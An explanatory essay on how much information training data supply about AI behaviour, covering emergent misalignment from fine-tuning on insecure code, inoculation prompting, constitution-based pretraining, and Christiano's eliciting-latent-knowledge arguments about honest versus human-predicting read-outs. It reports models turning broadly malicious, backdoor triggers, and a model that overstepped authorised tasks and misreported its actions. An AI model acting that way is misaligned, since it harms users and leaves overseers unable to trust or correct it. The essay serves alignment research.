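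Suppose developers want a maths tutor that solves every problem unless the pupil says it comes from an exam. A rival program that solves every problem, including those from exams, doesn't need the instruction about exams. If that instruction is ten tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1/16, it takes 40 bits. The two programs get the same score on GSM8K because its problems don't mention exams. Both are about half a kilobyte long, but the rival is 2^40 (about a trillion) times as probable.

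In the same example, developers who think of exams can add the exception with 40 bits, provided that the model understands and follows the instruction. (How much information it takes to point to a concept a model already has is discussed later.) Short programs are good evidence that a known requirement can be specified with little information, but much weaker evidence that training will satisfy a requirement nobody specified.

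Benchmark scores also leave much of a model's behaviour unspecified. A model with 78.4% accuracy gets more than a fifth of the answers wrong, and its score doesn't depend on which wrong answers it gives. If a program behaves differently on one input in 10,000, its average score changes by at most 0.01 percentage points. Someone who cares about that input has to test it separately and set a tolerance for it.

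The program lengths also leave out the work of finding the program. The model that Morris and colleagues trained on GSM8K went through 7,500 problems three times, making four attempts at each problem every time, which produced 90,000 rewards. If its accuracy started at 76% and never fell below that, the rewards could have carried up to about 72,000 bits, compared with the 208 bits of parameters they were used to set. Zhang and colleagues likewise found the word "Alright", a 17-bit change, by examining a model after reinforcement learning.

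Training may also fail to find a short program that exists. Reinforcement learning found a setting of 13 parameters that scored 91%. Supervised training adjusted the same parameters, so that setting was available to it too, but it reached only 83%. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and follows a particular objective rather than drawing Python scripts at random, so the behaviour it reaches may depend more on the objective than on the length of any script.

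Comparing the lengths of the shortest programs for an intended behaviour and a rival would be more informative, but even that is difficult when we have only upper bounds. If the shortest known program is 4,000 bits for the intended behaviour and 5,000 bits for the rival, the rival could still have an undiscovered 3,000-bit program.

Unintended behaviours may well have short programs too, and small adapters can produce misaligned behaviour, as the next section discusses. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to unsafe tasks to estimate how much easier those tasks become when a model's weights are released. They did not measure an unsafe task or any other unintended behaviour, so their results don't show whether intended behaviour has the shorter program.

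## Which generalisation do language models choose after narrow training?

Developers often fine-tune a model on one kind of task and then use it for many others. The fine-tuning data don't determine most of the model's behaviour elsewhere, so very different patterns of behaviour can fit the data equally well. Since 2025, several groups have tested which patterns language models adopt.

The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues described it in 2025. They trained a model on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw, such as overly loose file permissions. When they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, some of its answers were misogynistic or expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

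*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reuses the data and gives the original rates of misaligned answers, which were roughly 20% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, about 50% for the later GPT-4.1, and 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. An answer counts as misaligned if a second language model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

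At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples. The narrow rule is to write flawed code and otherwise behave as before, and the general rule is to be harmful on any subject. The narrow rule counts as the intended generalisation, even though flawed code is unwanted, because the code can stand in for any fault in a training set that developers would not want to spread. The reference distribution consists of the models that a given fine-tuning method produces from a given starting model, and the tolerance is a limit on the share of misaligned answers.

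GPT-4o's 20% rate of misaligned answers does not convert directly into missing bits. The rate describes one model's answers, but the formula uses the share of fine-tuned models that stay within the limit on misaligned answers. If that limit is 1%, a model that gives 5% misaligned answers is outside the intended region, as is one that gives 50%.

### Flawed code written for a class

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the controls for *Emergent misalignment*, the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but had an educational framing. The educational data still taught the model to write insecure code, and differed only in the apparent reason for writing it.

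How strongly flawed code suggests a malicious assistant depends on whether the user asked for it. Suppose a helpful assistant gives flawed code in 5% of its answers to ordinary requests, and a malicious one does so in 50%. Each flawed answer then shifts the odds towards "malicious" by a factor of ten, or 3.3 bits. Nine such answers offset initial odds of a billion to one against a malicious assistant, and 6,000 supply about 20,000 bits. If the user has asked for flawed code to show to a class, both assistants would provide it, so the same answer supplies no information about which assistant wrote it.

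The 20,000 bits are evidence only against an assistant that is helpful in every respect. A helpful assistant whose one bad habit is writing flawed code would write it at least as often as a malicious assistant, so whether the model ends up with that habit or a malicious character depends on its inductive bias.

### Small adapters and the easier solution

Very small changes to a model's weights can produce the general behaviour. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and their colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter is enough. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest version of the LoRA method described in the previous section, builds the change to a table of weights from one column of numbers and one row. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that is 10,000 numbers, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each. Making an ordinary assistant broadly misaligned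 therefore takes at most this much information, and probably far less, since 208 bits of weight changes were enough to improve a model's maths.

The narrow rule might have an equally short description, so comparing the narrow and general rules is more useful. Soligo and colleagues did this in 2026, and their comparison is the closest available to a measurement of a language model's bias between two named generalisations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one on measures of efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt describe the general solution as having the lower loss.

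A solution is usually called efficient if a small change to the weights lowers the loss a lot, and stable if the loss stays low when the weights are perturbed. Stability is closely related to the learning coefficient from singular learning theory.

We can convert efficiency into bits by choosing a probability distribution over weight changes. If the distribution is a bell curve centred on no change, the number of bits needed to specify a change grows with the square of its size. Suppose the general solution needs 1,000 bits and the narrow one requires a change that is 10% larger. The narrow solution then needs 1,210 bits, which is 210 more, before we account for stability. A narrower or wider bell curve would give a different gap, so we can use efficiency and stability to work out which solution training favours, but not by how many bits.

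Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using schedules that included repeated returns to large steps, which might move a model out of one solution and into another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both lower training loss and better behaviour on other subjects. The differences were small and shrank as they sampled more answers. All the runs used LoRA and may have reached the same solution, so the experiment shows only that changing the schedule is not an easy way to find a narrower one.

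### When the fine-tuning method reverses the outcome

Changing how much of the model can be trained had a much larger effect. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the insecure code, both by adjusting all of its weights and by training adapters of different ranks, where a higher rank allows a more complicated change.

| Method | Misaligned, out of all answers | Misaligned, out of coherent prose answers |
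|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| All weights | 0.3% | 1.6% or less |

Both figures fall as rank increases. The last column is included because models trained at higher ranks answered more of the questions with code, which would lower the first figure even if their prose were just as bad.

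The data were the same in every row, but training favoured the general rule when it updated only small adapters and the narrow rule when it updated all the weights. All four full fine-tuning runs, each with a different random seed, favoured the narrow rule. Suppose the intended region contains every model that gives no more misaligned answers than background noise would produce. Four successes in four runs then imply, with 95% confidence, that full fine-tuning produces a model in that region with probability above 47%, so at most about 1.1 bits are missing, as judged by these eight questions.

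Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the pretrained model already represents something like a malicious character. To locate it, they averaged the difference in a model's internal activity between misaligned and aligned answers, which gives a direction in the space of possible activity. Adding this direction to the activity of a second model that shared only its pretraining with the first made 2.83% of the second model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A rank-1 adapter has little capacity to learn a new habit that applies only to code, but it can strengthen an existing character that tends to write bad code.

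This resembles the trade-off in the experiments on shortcuts between description length and how well each label is predicted. The malicious character takes little information to switch on but predicts flawed code imperfectly, while a separate habit takes more information to store and predicts it better. Under full fine-tuning, misaligned answers did not exceed 0.75% at any checkpoint, even after 11 training steps, when most of the answers were still prose. The trade-off might instead have led one to expect the model to rely on the character at first and drop it as the data accumulated.

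The safety of full fine-tuning does not carry over to other data or other models. When Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice, about 22% of the answers were misaligned. They also note that Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment in 2025 by fully fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. In smaller Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, insecure code had little effect at any adapter rank.

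How obviously harmful the training data are does not explain why misalignment rates differ between datasets. Under full fine-tuning, advice on extreme sports was rated the most explicitly harmful of four datasets but led to only 6.4% misaligned answers, less than a third of the rate for medical advice. Ranking the four datasets by how strongly the malicious direction affected the training loss in the finished model did match their ranking by misalignment. However, two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24, and the test requires training the model first, so it is not yet much use as a warning.

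### Odd data and fragile results

Narrow training can cause broader misalignment even when the data contains nothing harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became misaligned on other subjects, while one trained on popular tastes did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the strange answers as a sign of ill intent. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues used the term "weird generalization" for related cases in which fine-tuning on narrow behaviour changes a model's behaviour more broadly.

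Learning a bad character may not fully explain why narrow training makes models broadly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from chemistry questions on a public forum, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either dataset led to broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers led to more. Upvoted chemistry answers are poor evidence of malice, so some of the effect probably comes from fine-tuning weakening the model's earlier safety training.

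Drake and Eberstadt tried to separate these two effects. On their measures, insecure and secure code moved the instruction-trained model back towards its state before instruction training by about the same amount. Only insecure code moved it in the malicious direction, and only with LoRA. This is good evidence for a distinct second effect in one family of models, but it doesn't rule out the partial undoing of instruction training as the cause in the chemistry experiment.

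Some published rates are also sensitive to experimental details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. When the researchers matched the lengths, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour as the training data changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold can substantially change the measured rate, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

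These problems make it nearly useless to compare 5% in one paper with 20% in another. They have less effect on comparisons within a single experiment, such as the one between adapter ranks, where the questions, the judge and the training data stay fixed.

### One added sentence

The educational control suggests that giving the model an innocent explanation for a fault can stop the fault from spreading. Tan and colleagues call their version of this inoculation prompting. In every training example, they include a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and they leave the instruction out when the model is in use.

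The simplest experiment trained a model on answers to maths problems that had all been rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the prompts for the same training answers began with "You always speak in Spanish.", the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English. With an instruction about capitals instead, it learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

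For emergent misalignment, the instruction was "You are a malicious, evil assistant." It almost eliminated broad misalignment from three datasets, including the one about artistic tastes, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt got a similar result by presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to none out of 800, so the true rate is probably below 0.4%. But the narrow behaviour also weakened, and insecure code fell from about 28% to 10% of the code the model wrote.

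That sentence has about eight tokens, so it contains at most 133 bits of information if each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000. A language model would predict most of the words fairly well, so a good code would need considerably fewer bits. Repeating the sentence in 6,000 examples adds no further information.

Yet the sentence can cancel far more than 133 bits of evidence. In the earlier calculation, 6,000 flawed answers supplied about 20,000 bits in favour of a malicious assistant. If the prompt asks for malice, an obedient assistant would also write flawed code, so the answers no longer distinguish between the two. Tan and colleagues similarly explain that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

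A sentence this short works only because the model has already learned what the words mean. Tan and colleagues tested this by first teaching a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. After that, "You are Bob." inoculated the model against Spanish, which it had not done before. Twelve characters were enough to specify the behaviour because the earlier training had supplied the rest of the description. The method worked less reliably with a second character, Alice, who wrote in capitals.

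Developers also need to know which trait to name. A sentence that described the subtle errors in the code prevented broad misalignment, but a similar sentence that left them out did not. The sentence therefore has to identify the rival generalisation, at least roughly, and developers face the same difficulty when they write discriminating examples. A rough description can be enough, since mentioning "an unusual token" without saying which one worked against a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour.

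Inoculation doesn't remove the unwanted behaviour from the model. Some prompts that merely mentioned writing code could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models. These models may have learned to misbehave only in certain contexts, which is a third rule that fits the training data. Such a model may fall outside the intended region when tested on every prompt a user might write, even though it falls inside on ordinary prompts. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so their results don't establish that inoculation works for reinforcement learning.

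### Teaching principles before fine-tuning

Inoculation changes what the fine-tuning data imply. Developers can also change the model before fine-tuning, by training it on documents that set out how it should behave. They often call a document of such principles a constitution.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The researchers first train a model on synthetic documents that describe a constitution's rules in various settings. Next they train it on answers that a model wrote with the constitution in its prompt, but they remove the constitution so that the trained model has to behave the same way without it. Finally they use reinforcement learning, with another model checking each answer against the rules.

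In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) started much earlier, by inserting first-person reflections into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. A second model wrote each reflection by considering the preceding text in light of a constitution. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training text. In one version, the reflections appeared throughout pretraining, and in another only in its final stage, known as midtraining. Every version then went through the same fine-tuning on conversations.

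The models that saw the reflections throughout followed the constitution more closely and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. On these dilemmas, their advantage over the models that saw the reflections late was about 4 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points at 3 billion, though the larger model had also trained on five times as much text. Late reflections were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

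Both versions learned from the same tokens. An idealised learner that follows the rules of probability ends up with the same beliefs whatever order the evidence comes in. These models generalised differently when the order changed, so the number of bits in the data cannot fully explain the result. Part of the difference may have a mundane cause, because training steps usually get smaller in the final stage and late documents then change the weights less.

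The reflections came to about 2.7 billion tokens, but like any reworked data, they add no information about what the researchers wanted beyond what came from the constitution, the instructions for writing reflections, the researchers' checks and whatever the second model had already learned about good conduct. If so much repetition helps a network generalise, it does so because of how networks learn.

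A larger test of late documents had mostly negative results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported experiments on a model similar to o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about systems that behave badly. A third copy skipped this stage. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and coding, without any safety training.

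On questions close to the documents, the copies differed in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On one benchmark, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the copies acted as agents, their average scores were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent to the model, whether the documents described good or bad behaviour.

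The two studies conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI added stories about AI systems late, and those stories demonstrated conduct without stating principles. Minder and colleagues also found that reflections added late did not improve choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Nobody has yet shown that the effects of early reflections would last through as much reinforcement learning as OpenAI's models undergo.

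### Good character and bad character

All this can be read hopefully. Human writing describes many decent people who behave consistently, and a model that has learned to predict that writing can represent such a person with little extra information. A few bits of guidance might then select good conduct across thousands of situations that nobody listed. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported results of this kind from OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits improved conduct across dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training had not covered.

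The same reasoning applies to villains, who are also common in human writing. If 6,000 examples of flawed code can push a model towards general malice, pretraining has made it possible to select that character with few examples too. The shifts back and forth in *An Emergent Mirage* suggest that neither character is hard to reach from the other, at least in the models tested there.

So the evidence supports a bias towards coherent characters much better than one towards good characters. Even the claim about coherence needs some qualification, because the results of training on different data look more like several loosely related bad characters than a single one. Drake and Eberstadt compared the malicious directions that resulted from training on code, medical, financial and sports data. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the closest pair scored 0.27 and the others between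 0.03 and 0.12, while repeated runs on the code data scored 0.75 to 0.84.

A small amount of information can have a large effect on generalisation in either direction. Developers can therefore specify good conduct with little information, but a minor flaw in the data, or an unusual set of musical tastes, can also supply the few bits that select something else. I expect the direction to depend mostly on what the training data imply about the assistant's motives, since the educational framing and the inoculation prompts changed those implications.

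A good character also leaves many decisions open. When a task needs access that nobody has granted, a conscientious assistant might stop and ask, or it might continue because the user clearly wants the job done. Both can be recognised as helpful, so choosing between them takes more bits of information.

A recent case of this choice involves OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, whose planned October release the company shelved in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform, without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give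 up when a task became hard.

The model's persistence may come from its training rather than from an inductive bias. If the training rewarded finished tasks and seldom penalised overstepping, the model may have learned what earned the most reward. Even if the training data fit both kinds of helpfulness equally well, this is only one model. If we treat it as one random draw that landed outside the intended region, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of landing inside is below 95%, so at least 0.07 bits were missing.

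## Is answering honestly a longer description than predicting what people would say?

Developers who know about a shortcut can contradict it by labelling cases where it fails. In 2021, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center described how a model trained on people's answers may learn to predict what those people would say rather than answer honestly. That rule is much harder to contradict because it fits whatever labels people produce.

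His example is a model that receives video of the last few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People produce the training data by answering questions of this kind about periods that have already passed. Two models could fit their answers equally well. Both contain the same world model, the part that represents how things are and what will happen, but they differ in the read-out, the part that turns this into an answer:

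- The honest read-out translates the question into the terms of the world model and translates the result back into English. Christiano calls a model with this read-out the intended model.
- The predictive read-out uses the world model to work out what the labellers would write. Christiano calls a model with this read-out the instrumental model.

Suppose the world model represents that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow in a way the labellers would not notice. If the question is whether Alice is in trouble, the honest model outputs "yes" and the predictive model outputs "no".

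### A deficit of 9,000 bits

Christiano illustrates the problem with round numbers that are not based on measurements. The world model takes N = 1 trillion bits to describe, the honest read-out 10,000 and the predictive read-out 1,000. The reference distribution is the 2^−K prior from the first section. The tolerance is zero, so a model must match every training label, and the intended region contains only the honest model.

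The honest model takes N + 10,000 bits in total, and the predictive model takes N + 1,000. Both include the same world model, so N cancels and the honest model is 9,000 bits longer. The odds against it are therefore 2^9,000 to 1, or about 10^2,709 to 1, and selecting it would take about 9,000 bits of additional information. That is less than a hundred-millionth of the length of either model.

More data of the same kind would not help, because both models fit every label and the honest one never gains on its rival.

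The predictive read-out is short in this example because a good world model already includes people, since it has to predict their behaviour. The read-out only has to point to one fact in that model, which is what someone will enter as the label. The honest read-out needs rules for expressing the world model's contents in English, and the meanings of words include a lot of detail that does not compress.

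But the honest read-out might also take information from the modelled people. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, Hubinger (2021) considers it quite plausible that this would remove the deficit. If the honest read-out could take 9,500 of its 10,000 bits from the world model, it would need only 500 more and would have a 500-bit advantage.

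Hubinger gives two cases where this would fail. The world model might represent people as collections of neurons, so that a read-out couldn't easily copy the meanings of words from any part of it. Or it might represent people's use of language and their biases and mistakes together, so the simplest way to copy the language would copy the mistakes too.

### Making the honest read-out pay for itself

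The honest model describes language twice, once in its read-out and once in the people who speak it. The predictive model describes the people and gets language from them. Christiano proposed doing the reverse, which is to describe language first and use it to save bits on the description of the people:

1. Collect questions that the labellers almost certainly answered correctly, so that the honest and predictive read-outs should agree on them.
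2. Describe both read-outs and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
3. Fill in the other half, which includes the people, but accept only versions in which the two read-outs agree on all the collected questions.

The third step saves bits because it rules out most versions. If only one version in 1,024 passes, it saves ten bits.

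The read-outs agree only if the modelled people use language correctly. Under the prior, a randomly drawn honest read-out uses language correctly with probability 2^−10,000. Christiano assumes the same probability for randomly drawn people, so requiring the read-outs to agree saves 10,000 bits.

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Half of the world model | N/2 |
| Honest read-out | 10,000 |
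| Predictive read-out | 1,000 |
| Other half of the world model | N/2 |
| Saved by requiring agreement | −10,000 |
| Total | N + 1,000 |

One reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the two read-outs, which would make the total N + 2,000. Christiano replied that the 1,000 bits are needed to describe how to look up what people say, and do not affect how often randomly drawn people would say something correct.

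The saving depends on randomly drawn people being no better at language than a randomly drawn read-out. If one random draw of people in 2^4,000 used language correctly, agreement would save only 4,000 bits and the honest read-out would still be at a 6,000-bit disadvantage. Christiano gives an extreme case in which the world model simulates physics from the Big Bang until creatures with language evolve. Competent speakers might then be common among the possible versions.

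The order of the steps also matters. Hubinger agreed with another reader that it would be a mistake to fix the whole world model before drawing the read-outs. Two separately drawn read-outs agree everywhere only if the same function is drawn twice, which squares its probability. The honest function would then need 20,000 bits and the predictive one 2,000, doubling the deficit to 18,000.

At best, the method removes the honest model's disadvantage. Replacing one read-out with a copy of the other always makes them agree and takes few bits to describe, so agreement can never save more than the 10,000 bits that the honest read-out added. At N + 1,000 bits, the new model is exactly as probable as the predictive model alone, so if these are the only candidates, choosing between them takes one more bit. The new model also contains both read-outs, and they agree on every question in the training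 set, so nothing yet determines which one should answer questions outside it.

### Using better labels to break the tie

To favour the honest read-out, developers could add cases that would fool an ordinary labeller, such as well-hidden blackmail, and label them more carefully, using extra cameras, several people's answers and help from AI systems. This rules out a model that predicts ordinary labellers, but not one that predicts the careful process. If predicting the careful process takes 2,000 bits to describe, the honest read-out still takes 8,000 bits more.

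Christiano therefore combined careful labels with the agreement step. The agreement step uses questions that ordinary labellers get right. The full training set also includes some that they get wrong but the careful process gets right. One read-out must fit the full training set, while the other only has to agree with the first on the easier questions.

| Read-out that gives the answers | Read-out used for checking | Cost of both | Saved by agreement | Total |
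|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts ordinary labellers | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | The same | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
| Predicts the careful process | Predicts ordinary labellers | At least 2,000 | At most 1,000, by assumption | At least N + 1,000 |

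The honest read-out in the first row is 1,000 bits shorter than most of its competitors. The comparison is weakest in the last row, which relies on Christiano's expectation that the two labelling processes agree on easy questions in most versions of the world, so that requiring agreement saves little. If it saved 1,500 bits and describing the pair took 2,000, the total would be N + 500 and the wrong read-out would be shorter than the honest one.

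The careful process must also be harder to predict than an ordinary labeller. Christiano hoped to ensure this by using AI assistants as large as the model, which the model could not easily simulate. But predicting ordinary labellers efficiently might require equally complicated methods, which would eliminate the 1,000-bit lead.

### When the labels are systematically wrong

Christiano's second reason for worry applies even if the honest read-out is shorter. Suppose labellers count the chairs in a room and miss one hidden behind another. If the world model represents both the chair and the reason people overlook it, only the predictive read-out matches the mistaken label.

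Even a small error rate matters. Suppose labellers make predictable mistakes on one in 1,000 yes/no questions. The honest model does best by assigning a 99.9% probability to the label matching its own answer. Encoding the labels then takes about 10 bits for each mistaken label and 0.0014 bits for each correct one, an average of 0.0114 bits per label. With a predictive model that also predicts the mistakes, encoding the labels takes almost no bits.

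If the honest model started with a 9,000-bit lead, it would lose that lead after about 789,000 labels, 789 of them wrong. After 10 million labels, it would be about 105,000 bits behind. If the error rate were cut to one in 10,000, the honest model would still lose its lead after about 6.1 million labels. Random slips such as typing errors do not have this effect, because neither model can predict them.

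Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, treat these errors as less fundamental than the difference in description length. If 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest read-out, it could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. With a billion examples, the rate might need to be as low as one in a billion. They suggest several ways to get closer to such rates:

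- Penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better. In the chair example, this does harm only if people confidently reject the true count.
- Train another AI system to point out how a human judgement might be wrong, and leave the example out if the person becomes unsure.
- Look for the few examples that have the most influence on whether the model predicts people, then relabel or discard them.

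These methods reduce the number of mistakes, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano discussed the related task of inferring people's values from their behaviour. He said that no data cleanly separate people's errors from their values, so the distinction has to come from the prior or from assumptions about how people make decisions.

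### Other ways to exploit the agreement step

Hubinger examined the proposal as a contest between a defender, who proposes a reference distribution, and an attacker, who looks for an unintended model that is at least as probable as the intended one. Most of the attacks work because the agreement step can enforce almost any condition, so it can save bits for unintended models too.

For example, a predictive model could leave its whole world model to the last step and accept only logically consistent versions. Suppose this saves a million bits. The honest model could require consistency as well as agreement, but the two savings may overlap. If consistency alone determines 6,000 of the 10,000 bits about language, agreement saves only another 4,000, and the honest model's description is again longer, by 6,000 bits.

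A second attack uses the training inputs. If the condition applies to the training videos, a model can require that the second half of each video be predictable from the first. This saves bits on the world model by using the training data before training begins. Hubinger thinks this probably defeats the original version of the proposal.

Requiring agreement on every possible input, not only on the training set, removes that advantage. But the honest and predictive read-outs should disagree when people are mistaken. The condition must therefore apply only to questions that the modelled people would understand, which allows a third attack that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". If the modelled people understand nothing, the condition never applies, so every version that models people this way passes. Such people take very few bits to describe, so passing versions are common and agreement saves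 almost nothing.

One possible solution is to require agreement on basic facts about the world, with a definition of "basic" that doesn't depend on the modelled people. Hubinger thinks such a definition may not be hard to find.

The way networks store information causes another difficulty. One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that counting bits makes sense for a search through separate programs, but not for SGD, which moves gradually through continuous parameters. The usual answer is to put a Gaussian prior on changes to the weights, as in the earlier comparison of narrow and general misalignment. But that prior penalises the square of each change, so one change of size 10 has a penalty of 100, while two changes of size 5 have a total penalty of 50. The prior therefore favours splitting every change between the two stages, including changes that encode how people answer questions,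 which the proposal needs to leave entirely to the last stage.

### What counts as the honest answer

A commenter on Hubinger's analysis questioned whether open-ended questions have a single honest answer. "How many chairs are in this room?" specifies what to report, but "How should I go about designing a chair?" has very many truthful answers, and choosing among them requires knowing what the person asking cares about. A read-out that chooses well may contain something close to a prediction of that person, which makes the distinction between honest and predictive read-outs less clear.

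Christiano replied by proposing to train on comparisons, penalising an answer only if it is much more wrong than another. He would first get reliable answers to closed questions, then let people use those answers to debate which response to an open question is best. The commenter objected that this moves much of the problem to the judging stage, where a model might predict human judgements instead of judging honestly.

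I think the objection limits the proposal without making it pointless. If the world model represents that someone entered a data centre and erased the security footage, the answer "nobody entered" is false, and that doesn't depend on the right way to design a chair. Counting bits makes most sense for questions like this one, where the intended region is fairly easy to define.

### When the model's concepts do not match ours

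The 2021 proposal assumes that the predictive read-out relies on people already in the world model. Christiano and colleagues soon moved to a case where the read-out doesn't need those people. In it, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by choosing actions whose predicted video looks good. Some action sequences might let a thief take the diamond while the camera still shows it in place. Getting the model to report such facts is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

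Here the honest read-out has to map the model's concepts onto human ones. The Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes learning this mapping as the core difficulty. "The diamond is in the vault" is a fairly simple function of the world model if the model records what is at every point in space, but the function may be far longer if the model represents the room using molecules, atoms or fields.

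The predictive read-out can avoid the mapping by computing, from the predicted video, what a person would conclude from watching it. Its length depends on how people reason, and it doesn't have to grow when the world model does.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off under fixed rules. People in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of objects that move, flicker or stay still. A read-out that reports honestly on these objects must store the pattern of cells that makes up each one, while one that predicts what people would say needs only the rules they use to think about objects.

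Suppose people recognise five kinds of object and their rules take 2,000 bits to describe. If each pattern has 100 cells and takes one bit per cell, the honest read-out needs 500 bits, which makes it 1,500 bits shorter than the one that predicts what people would say. If each pattern has 10,000 cells and the patterns do not compress, the honest read-out needs 50,000 bits and is 48,000 bits longer. The two read-outs are equally long at 400 cells per pattern. Which one is shorter therefore depends on how far the world model's concepts are from ours.

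Offsetting the length of the honest read-out with bits saved elsewhere does not solve this version of the problem. Requiring the two read-outs to agree saves bits in describing the people in the world model, but the predictive read-out can now include its own small model of a labeller. This is why Christiano and colleagues came to treat the 2021 problem as a special case.

### Penalties other than length

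If penalising length favours the wrong read-out, developers could penalise something else. Christiano and colleagues consider several options and, for each, describe a situation in which it might fail.

The first is computing time. An honest read-out might look up an answer that the world model has already computed, while a predictive one has to reason from the video as a person would. This favours the honest read-out if human-style reasoning is slow. But when the world model is large enough, even looking up an answer may take longer than predicting what a person would say.

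Another approach is to penalise dependence on the final predicted video. The theft of the diamond comes before any evidence of it on camera, so an honest read-out could answer earlier in the computation. But suppose the thief first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether it will be stolen. A read-out that stops as soon as it can predict either the truth or people's beliefs would answer "safe".

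A more promising method compares answers across many inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action leads to tampering 49% of the time and, independently, to a successful defence of the diamond 1% of the time. Suppose also that people don't know the action helps with tampering. The diamond looks safe in about half of the videos, and a person who considers tampering and a real defence equally likely would attribute about half of these videos to each. A predictive read-out therefore reports each event about 25% of the time but hardly ever reports both together. If its two answers were independent, it would report both about 6% of the time. An honest read-out reports tampering 49% of the time and a successful defence 1% of the time, and its two answers are independent.

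This test uses information about how answers relate to each other, which individual labels don't provide. A predictive read-out could still pass by adjusting its answers so that the pattern doesn't appear, but that takes extra computation. Christiano and colleagues regard it as an open question whether some set of tests would make an honest read-out need less computation than a predictive one.

A more general version of the two-stage idea also remains possible. A model could specify only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are hard, sparkly and rare, then search its own world model for something that fits. It could check the result against the remaining facts about diamonds. This could make the honest read-out much shorter, since the search would supply most of the mapping. However, it is hard to define the search so that it can't return "whatever people would call a diamond".

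Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later suggestion to reward read-outs whose answers vary more with the state of the world model. A predictive read-out can earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would consider possible. When predicting people is much simpler and faster than translating honestly, this randomised version is also simpler and faster than honest translation.

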